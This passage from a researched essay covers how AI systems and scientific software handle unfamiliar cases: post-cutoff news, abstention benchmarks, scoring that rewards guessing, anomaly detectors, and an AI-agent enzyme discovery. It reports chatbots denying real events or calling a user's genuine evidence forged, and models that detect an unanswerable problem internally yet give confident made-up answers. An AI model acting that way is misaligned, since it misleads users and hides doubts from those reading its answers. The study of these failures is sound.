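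The researchers could score the lists because all 90 patients eventually received a diagnosis. Rare diseases already have names, and a model may have read about them. If a patient had a new disease, every name on the list would be wrong. The instructions also asked for the most plausible specific diseases and did not offer "no known disease" as an answer. A similar study of new diseases would have to include patients the network still cannot diagnose, and nobody could yet score the answers.

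Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, ran a test closer to the X-ray experiments that withheld diseases from training. They further trained language models on hospital notes covering 12 types of disease, then tested them on 409 notes covering six other types. Half of these notes lacked enough evidence for a firm diagnosis. The extra training raised the models' average accuracy at recognizing these uncertain cases from about 5% to 47%. Accuracy was between 59% and 66% on the disease types included in the extra training, so the skill carried over only partly to the new types.

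The six withheld types were missing only from the extra training, and the models' original training data almost certainly covered them. The uncertainty came from missing evidence about known diseases, as when a heart patient has had no conclusive scan of the arteries. Recognizing such cases is a form of ambiguity rejection. A new disease, by contrast, can produce complete and consistent test results that match no known disease.

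### Undescribed diseases and invented ones

None of these studies gave a language model patients with a disease unknown to medicine. Records of the first COVID-19 patients would probably make a poor test, because current models were trained on many descriptions of the disease and could recognize it with its name removed. Models trained before 2020 had not seen those descriptions, but they are weak by current standards. A better test could use diseases that researchers first described after a recent model's knowledge cutoff, with records written before the diseases had names. It should also include patients with rare but known diseases, since a model that called every difficult case new would otherwise get a perfect score.

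A language model could also make the opposite error and accept an invented disease as real. For example, if a patient's record mentioned "Halden pneumonia", which does not exist, the model might describe its symptoms and recommend a treatment.

A model that rejected every unfamiliar disease name would avoid accepting invented diseases, but it would also dismiss the first reports of a real new one. To a model trained entirely on text from before 2020, "COVID-19" is just as unfamiliar as the invented "Halden pneumonia". The model cannot tell from the name alone which disease is real, so it would have to say that it does not recognize the term and ask for evidence, such as laboratory results or reports of other patients. A test that uses only invented diseases would not detect wrongful dismissals, because a model that rejects every unfamiliar name would get a perfect score.

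## Chatbots told of events after their training

Developers usually release a language model months after its knowledge cutoff, and people then use it for months more, so users often mention events missing from its training data. These events are new only to the model, unlike AIDS in early 1981, which nobody could look up. A chatbot with a search tool can look them up, but it first has to treat the user's claim as worth checking.

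### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model's pre-training data ended in 2024, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, Gemini accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images, according to his account, which BusinessGhana reported.

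Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologized.

The headlines were the same both times, but with search off, all the evidence came from the user, who could have forged it. A search tool returns pages the user did not write, so it makes sense for a model to give them more weight than pasted articles.

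Even without search, Gemini had good reason to accept the date. People can only use a model after its training, so every conversation takes place after the cutoff, often by a year or more. If a model's data ends in 2024, the current year is more likely to be 2025 than 2024, even before anyone offers proof. Gemini also described signs of forgery in genuine material, which goes further than withholding judgement.

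### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later Brian Barrett, an editor at the magazine Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". According to *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, it blamed the user's "confusion" on causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises live web results, also rejected the premise. Anthropic's Claude first said it had no information about such an event, then searched the web.

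| System | Evidence from the user | Search | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, at first | Articles, images, search results | Off | Called the evidence fake |
| Gemini 3, later | The same | On | Accepted the date |
| ChatGPT | A question | Available, apparently unused | Denied the event |
| Perplexity | A question | Available, but the answer was out of date | Denied the event |
| Claude | A question | Used after a first reply | Reported no information, then looked it up |

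The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. But this does not fully explain the mistake, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, so an automatic router decides which questions need it. The companies do not disclose how their routers work.

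Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it. If the system flagged the question because the claim sounded improbable, it did less checking on the kind of claim that most needed it.

Marcus blames the language models. He also suspected that OpenAI had quickly patched this question, because ChatGPT no longer made the mistake when he tried it a couple of hours later. The Tow Center's test doesn't show whether OpenAI patched the question or a router searches only some of the time. Either way, some part of the system still has to recognize that a question may concern recent news. If a router classifies such a question as an ordinary one about a politician, it will not search.

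### When doubt is reasonable

Users do submit false claims, sometimes with convincing forgeries. After Maduro's capture, pictures that appeared to show guards escorting him across an airfield spread online before officials released any real ones. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* identified some of them by the watermark of Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found another whose maker said he had used AI. A chatbot that correctly called these pictures fake would still have been wrong to conclude that the capture had not happened.

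Scepticism about surprising claims also helps chatbots resist propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots also repeated these falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did.

The mistake is to treat a missing record as evidence when no record could exist. Suppose that a claim about a president's capture has a 10% chance of being true before the model takes its training data into account. If the capture happened before the cutoff, the data would almost certainly mention it, with perhaps a 1% chance that it didn't. Finding no mention then lowers the probability to

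$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.1\%$$

If a claimed event falls after the cutoff, the training data contains no mention of it whether the claim is true or false. The chance of finding no mention if the claim is true is therefore 1 instead of 0.01, and the claim's probability stays at 10%. "I have no record of that" is a correct answer for events before or after the cutoff, but it supports "That didn't happen" only for events before it.

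*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training examples that teach a model to distinguish unfamiliar events before its training cutoff from events after it. The model has a stated cutoff of December 2035 and is asked about invented events. In the preferred answers, it says that it has no record of events dated 2030 to 2035 and that later events postdate its cutoff. The rejected answers are confident fabrications.

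These rules depend on knowing when the event happened. People who ask about breaking news often leave out the date, so a chatbot has to allow that an unfamiliar event may have happened this morning.

### The present as a hypothetical

A chatbot may treat reports of recent events as fictional even when it finds them through search. In February 2026 a user of Gemini 3 Pro posted extracts from the reasoning that the model displays before its answers. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had described news pages from 2026 as possible satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it interpreted the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but wasted much effort first.

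Another user suggested that this was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions or false context in the text a chatbot reads. This is only a guess, but it is plausible, since a model trained to distrust strange context might distrust strange news too.

There is better evidence that telling a model the date does not fully update it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's current year both by asking for it and by supplying a phrase such as "In 1960 there" to see which verb came next. "Was" implies that 1960 is in the past, and "will" that it is in the future. The second method defines the current year as the first one for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones.

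In 13 models without instruction training, the verbs implied a year that was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data. Instruction-trained models were then given prompts that stated a different year, with 351 years tested in all. They reported the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but their verbs implied it in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted years moved the verbs to the intended year in one of eight models.

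A model can therefore report the right date and still continue sentences as if it were an earlier year. The researchers used fairly small open models, and a wrong verb tense is much less serious than accusing someone of forgery. Still, if the date Gemini reports is also separate from the date it assumes when writing, that could explain why stating the date was not enough.

### Answering when there is no answer

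Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks about events that nobody could have predicted, in order to locate the point where a model's knowledge ends. It reports refusal rates after that point ranging from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are from Google, so the developer alone doesn't explain the difference. A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model will handle news well when a user states it as fact.

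*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 models and over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise. Others lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others are "stale", meaning that the right answer may have changed since the model's training. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

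Larger models did not abstain more reliably than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models from which developers had built them. The reasoning models' abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

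The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so the failure came partly from the models' learned defaults. But the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models in the study are now old.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined these unreported doubts in five small open reasoning models. It used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Although the models were instructed to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, they abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems in the main test. In some failures, the model invented an answer. For example, one model made up a $9.99 handling charge to calculate the savings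 on an appliance. In others, the model kept reconsidering the problem until it ran out of space.

The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at various points, such as after the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In over half the cases where a model had been repeating itself, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one or more of these points. The models could often also explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers told them it was unanswerable when asking for the explanation.

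Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values $x$ and estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Training sets the weights $\theta$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe learned from 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it exceeded 80% for most models, compared with 50% for guessing.

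A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up traces of editing, because researchers created the unsolvable problems by altering solvable ones. A practical test by Liu and colleagues gives some reassurance. They used the probe to monitor the model's reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the probe indicated an unsolvable problem. This raised abstention to between 61% and 78% and changed accuracy on solvable problems by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

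Recognizing a problem and reporting it therefore appear to be separate abilities. A model can detect that something is wrong and still give a confident answer, which hides the problem from anyone who reads only the answer. This is easier to fix than the failure of the cat-and-dog classifier, whose features don't distinguish a fox from a dog, because the model already has the necessary information and only has to include it in the answer. But the probe needed thousands of labelled examples of unsolvable problems, and it may not work on kinds of problem missing from those examples.

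Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence that internal signals affect abstention. They wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for one name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. Subtracting the average internal values for the real names from those for the invented ones gives a direction, $\hat r$. They then added a multiple $m$ of it to the values $x$ in one of the model's layers:

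$$x' = x + m\,\hat r$$

A positive $m$ in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, abstain more often, and a negative $m$ made it abstain less often. The positive setting also made it decline more questions it could have answered. The direction overlapped with those for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, so changing one kind of abstention tended to change the others. As with the invented "Halden pneumonia", unfamiliarity alone doesn't show that a novel is fictitious, so a stronger signal cannot separate false claims from recent news.

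### Why scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and rank them with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

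Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer 70 correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on them, gets six right, and scores 76. It ranks higher despite giving 24 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, answering is better than abstaining when

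$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. This is Chow's reject rule in the form of an exam. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper's text gives two, but its formula gives three.) The guessing model then loses 72 points for its 24 mistakes and finishes with 4, while the cautious one still has 70.

Ordinary scoring may be particularly misleading for news, because an old answer is usually still right. Suppose a model is asked to name the presidents of 100 countries, five of which have changed presidents since it was trained. It would score 95 by giving the names it learned in training, and zero by replying "my information may be out of date" each time.

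The proposed penalty would not necessarily correct this. If a model gives a 99% probability to Maduro still being in office, it will pass a 90% confidence threshold on the day of his capture. The penalty discourages guesses that have low confidence, but here the model first has to lower its confidence because time has passed. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess either, because a model can still gain points by guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

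Their argument explains why guessing would persist, but it does not measure how much guessing the scoring causes. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of successive versions of a model during its training is consistent with it, since the model became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies the opposite incentive by giving partial credit for "I don't know" and stating the amount in the question. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns 0.6, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 60%.

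### Models of late 2026

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The design resembles the altered medical exam, except that both versions included the option to abstain. The models received no source papers and answered each version three times.

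When the right answer was present, the models abstained on between 0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) and 63% (ChatGPT Astra) of the questions. The three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49%, and the two Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

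ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions with a right answer and 74% of those without one. The test had equal numbers of each, so about 54% of its abstentions were on questions without a right answer. That is only slightly more than the 50% expected if it had abstained equally often on both kinds.

Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the right answer is available, but a model that doesn't know a particular Arctic finding is right to abstain in both versions, because it can't tell whether the correct option is missing. The small increase in abstentions may therefore reflect gaps in knowledge as much as poor judgement about when to abstain. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra always chose an answer, which may be the more serious fault.

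ChatGPT Astra had the highest overall score, 54%. This score counts both right answers and abstentions when no option was right. A model that always abstained would have scored 50%.

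## The ozone hole and AI searches for the unexpected in science

When a chatbot declines to answer, someone else has to find out whether the question had an answer. Scientific software has long treated doubtful measurements similarly, storing them but flagging them as possible errors. In 1984, NASA's software flagged the first satellite readings of the Antarctic ozone hole this way.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, and suggested chlorine compounds as the cause. By 1984 the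 ozone layer over the Survey's Halley station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. NASA's instruments had been measuring ozone from orbit for years, but the agency had published nothing about the loss.

Textbooks often tell a story in which carelessly written software delayed NASA's discovery of the low ozone readings. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* says that NASA scientists programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only when they searched the full record.

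### What happened to the flagged readings

The satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and software estimated ozone from these measurements using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that these profiles covered ozone totals from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged totals below 180. The profiles were a fixed list, like a classifier's categories, but the software could flag a reading that fitted none of them.

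McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, defended the limit in a letter printed in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The main instrument made 50 million measurements a year, some inevitably faulty, and nobody had reported a reliable value below 180 before 1983. But with a fixed limit, spring ozone could decline for several years without being flagged.

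The readings fell below 180 units in October 1983. The team was about nine months behind in processing the data and reached these readings in the summer of 1984, when the number of flags suddenly jumped. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life, but ruled out a fault. It then compared the readings with the only ground measurements it had for that month, from the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 units.

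The South Pole figure was wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but the station's scientists did not retract it until 1986. New South Pole measurements in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Hansen (2012) quotes Bhartia saying that by then the team had a "high degree of confidence" that the hole was real.

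McPeters traces the popular story to a colleague who gave a wrong answer on a television programme. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, admits he repeated the story before checking it. The NASA team has an obvious interest in correcting the story, but the December summary predates the British paper by five months, so the claim that nobody at NASA noticed before the paper came out is false.

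Farman remembered it less favourably. In an oral history interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking, because nobody had programmed the computer to report how much it was setting aside. Bhartia and McPeters give a different account of who was paying attention, but both accounts treat the number of flags as the important clue. A single reading of 170 units among 50 million is probably a fault. A fault is much less likely if most readings over one region fall below the limit in the same month while the rest of the world looks normal. The CDC's drug requests in 1981 were informative for the same reason.

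Schmidt blames poor communication more than software. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm low ozone values of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team, which had not yet processed that month's data. The archive of ground measurements the team used did not include Halley's. A Japanese scientist, Chubachi, also reported low ozone over another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed.

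The British team did not rely on a limit to detect the ozone loss. Shanklin had compared new readings with old ones to reassure visitors at an open day that spray cans were harmless, and he expected the readings to match. When they didn't, he could check whether one odd year was part of a trend because Halley's continuous record went back to 1956.

A flag meaning "probably an error" can hide a discovery, but in this case it hid the ozone hole only from people who used the unflagged data. The NASA team's first sign of the hole was the rise in flags, and the false reading from the South Pole caused most of the delay that followed. The software had kept the flagged measurements, so the team could recover them by extending the standard profiles to lower totals and reprocessing the data. Later checks found only small errors in the resulting maps.

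### How CMS decides which collisions to keep

The CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider cannot recover data it has rejected. Protons collide inside it 40 million times a second, too often to record everything. Its first stage of selection, the level-1 trigger, keeps about 100,000 events a second and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Most triggers look for signatures that physicists have specified in advance. If an undiscovered particle left a different signature, CMS could discard the evidence every time, much as the popular story says NASA discarded evidence of the ozone hole.

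CMS therefore also runs two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA. Both learn from collisions recorded without any selection, so their training reflects ordinary physics rather than any theory of what a new particle would look like. For each event, AXOL1TL receives the momentum and direction of up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four muons, and four electrons or photons, along with the missing momentum. CICADA uses the pattern of energy deposited in the detector.

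AXOL1TL is based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) explains that such a network learns to rebuild common collisions well and struggles with unusual ones. Since 2025, according to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, AXOL1TL's score has been the squared difference between the original values $x_i$ and the rebuilt values $x_i'$:

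$$S(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

Suppose three values describe each event. If the network rebuilds an ordinary event (5, 3, 2) as (4.8, 3.1, 2), the score is 0.05. Third values as high as 9 were rare in its training data, so it might rebuild an unusual event (5, 3, 9) as (5.5, 3.4, 4), for a score of about 25.4.

Earlier versions saved time by skipping the rebuilding step. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) gives their score as the sum of the squared compressed values, $\sum_j \mu_j^2$. Training pushes these values towards zero for common events, so a large sum suggests an unusual event.

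Neither score directly tests for new physics. An autoencoder may rebuild a simple input well even if its training data contained nothing similar, much as Glow gave house numbers a high likelihood. A new particle that produced only a few ordinary-looking jets could therefore get a low score.

In 2024 the two detectors selected more than four billion events for storage, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026). The events that no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's output, or fewer than 1,000 a second. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among AXOL1TL's selections, and the rarer and more energetic ones are the most enriched. This is evidence that the detector works, but it also means that the detector selects for rarity. Physicists have not yet searched these events for anything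 new, so the events have led to no discoveries so far.

A separate, completed CMS search of collisions recorded between 2016 and 2018 shows how physicists would decide whether unusual events point to a new particle. Five methods scored pairs of jets for unusual internal structure, and each kept the most unusual 1%. The researchers then looked for an excess of these events at a particular mass, because a new particle would produce many similar events there. One method needed a different threshold at each mass because it would otherwise have flagged heavy events merely for being rare.

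The largest excess any method found was 2.9 standard deviations. At a single mass, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 540 tries. With many masses and five methods, one such result is unremarkable. Particle physicists normally require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

The researchers also tested one of the approaches on the top quark, which physicists discovered in 1995. The software separated events containing top quarks from the background without labels identifying them. By examining which measurements had influenced the score, the researchers then worked out that the excess had a mass of about 173 GeV, three prongs and a bottom quark, which matches a decaying top quark. This is stronger evidence than there is for Shanghai's pneumonia system, because the method's result matched a known answer. But the methods' generality made all five less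 sensitive to the simulated particles than a search designed for them.

ATLAS, another large detector at the collider, has since added its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. Giacalone reports that its first stage currently accepts one event a second, against a target of 500, and its second stage accepts one every ten seconds, against a target of 10 a second.

### Odd galaxies in the Hubble archive

Astronomers have a different problem. Their archives already hold far more images than anyone can look at. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive*, searched small images of individual objects from the Hubble Space Telescope's entire archive. Their software, AnomalyMatch, learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It ranks the images, a person labels some of those near the top as interesting or not, and the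 software trains again with the new labels.

The European Space Agency, where both astronomers work, announced the results in January 2026. The search took about two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the highest-ranked images themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 anomalies, roughly one in 77,000 images. More than 800 of them had not appeared in the scientific literature.

Most of the 800 were new examples of known kinds of object, such as colliding galaxies or galaxies whose gravity bends the light from others behind them. A few dozen fitted no existing class. These are better candidates for new phenomena, although some may be hard to classify only because their images are small and blurry.

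O'Ryan and Gómez describe the method as a way to find anomalies "specifically sought by a user". Once a person has rejected a few scratches and satellite trails, the software learns to rank others like them lower, which keeps the number of false alarms manageable. But if an astronomer dismisses a real but unfamiliar object as a camera fault, the software will rank similar objects lower too, and astronomers may not look at them again.

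### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) says the scientists gave "only high-level direction".

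Zhang Mengran (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* ("AI agents autonomously discover an unknown enzyme system"), describes how about 950 agents searched in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20. While reading the raw DNA next to one unusual enzyme, an agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, the repeats and a neighbouring gene whose role is unclear.

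The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, short RNAs copied from a repeated stretch of DNA guide an enzyme to its target.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that ordinary software would have missed this family because it sorts sequences by features that researchers choose beforehand. Records of the agents' work show that Claude found the family by examining the DNA directly, and the researchers link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent noticed ART without already having a concept of it, by recognizing a familiar kind of oddity where it was not expected. Doctors in 1981 did something similar when they found a known pneumonia in men with no apparent reason to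 have it.

The agent then compared the system with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted its finding for human review. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the lab that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. This is good evidence that the system is active and not a database error, but it doesn't show whether anyone had seen the system before. The main check on that was the literature search, which covers only published work.

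Researchers in Copenhagen soon objected. In the CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they had studied the structures since 2022 and had been sharing their work with Claude.

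Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. The Irish Times also ran the story, under the title *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

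If Anthropic is right, the agent recognized ART independently, but people in Copenhagen had recognized it first. In that case, ART was new to the published literature and to the agent, though not to science. If the model had been exposed to the Copenhagen work, the agent might have recalled the finding instead of noticing it. And if Anthropic's scientists had steered the agents towards repeats, much of the credit for recognizing them would belong to people. The records of the agents' work could help show whether the scientists did so, but they cannot rule out that the model had learned about the repeats in training.

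By early October 2026, biologists had noticed and named ART, but nobody knew what it did, so they had not identified it in the fuller sense. The CDC had similarly counted and described AIDS cases before anyone found the virus.

### Altered laws and old books

The agents in these searches looked for unusual data. A harder test is whether a model can abandon a theory it has learned when the data contradict it. *NewtonBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zheng, Tam and colleagues, tests whether language models can discover altered versions of known physical laws by running simulated experiments. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics.

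If gravity weakened with distance $r$ as $1/r^{1.5}$ instead of $1/r^{2}$, doubling the distance would divide the force by about 2.8 instead of 4, so two measurements would be enough to reject Newton's law. A model that still used the textbook formula would give the wrong answer, however much physics it had learned.

The best models of 2025 found many of the simpler altered laws, but they succeeded much less often as the systems became more complicated, and even a little measurement noise hurt their results. The stronger models sometimes did worse when they could run code, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted reasonably well. Later models may do much better. The test is also easier than real science in one respect, because the models are told there is a law to find. NASA's team first had to decide whether its low readings reflected a real change in the atmosphere or a failing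 instrument.

Another approach is to train a model only on old texts and ask it about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Unlike an altered law, general relativity is a real discovery that required new concepts, and experiments have since confirmed it.

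Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models on text that ends in 1913, but at 4 billion parameters the models are tiny by current standards. There is also far less old text than modern text, so a failure might only mean that the model was too weak to do physics at all. A success would also be open to doubt, because one misdated book or modern preface in the training data could give away the answer, as could a question that hinted that gravity might be a matter of geometry.

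Some of the evidence for Einstein's theory was already available in 1911. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. They had tried to explain the difference with an undiscovered planet, and later with dust near the sun. A model trained on their books would have those explanations in its training data too, and to pass Hassabis's test it would have to produce a different one.

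## Three driverless-car failures: Tempe 2018, San Francisco 2023 and 2025

A driverless car has only seconds to respond to something unexpected. Its software detects objects using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). It then labels the objects, predicts where they will go and plans a path around them. A wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and a wrong manoeuvre. The car also needs a fallback for when this process fails, such as a human driver, an automatic stop or a call to remote staff.

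In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a driverless car's software kept changing its label for a woman crossing the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a car's software mislabelled a collision and then carried out a standard manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian along the street. During a power cut there in 2025, driverless cars sent requests for help faster than people could answer them.

### Tempe, March 2018: a label that kept changing

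On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an Uber operator behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

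Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It had the "none of these" option that an ordinary classifier lacks. But the software treated "other" objects as if they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. Liu, Robertson and colleagues propose the opposite default, which is to slow down first.

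For a vehicle or bicycle, the software predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and its typical goal, such as travelling along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. If an object is 4 metres to the left of the car's path and, a second later, 3 metres, the two positions show that it is approaching at 1 metre per second and will be in the way in three seconds. If the label changes between the two measurements, the software has only the second position, which gives no speed or direction, so it predicts that the object will stay 3 metres away.

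This happened repeatedly in Tempe:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
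| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right, which could have worked if she had been standing still. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and that maneuver was no longer possible.

The software kept changing its label for the woman, and it also predicted her path wrongly. Whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to use more than one position, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to such objects. She was actually walking across that lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk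 the goal of crossing the road. It could have predicted a crossing from her speed only if it had kept the pedestrian label continuously.

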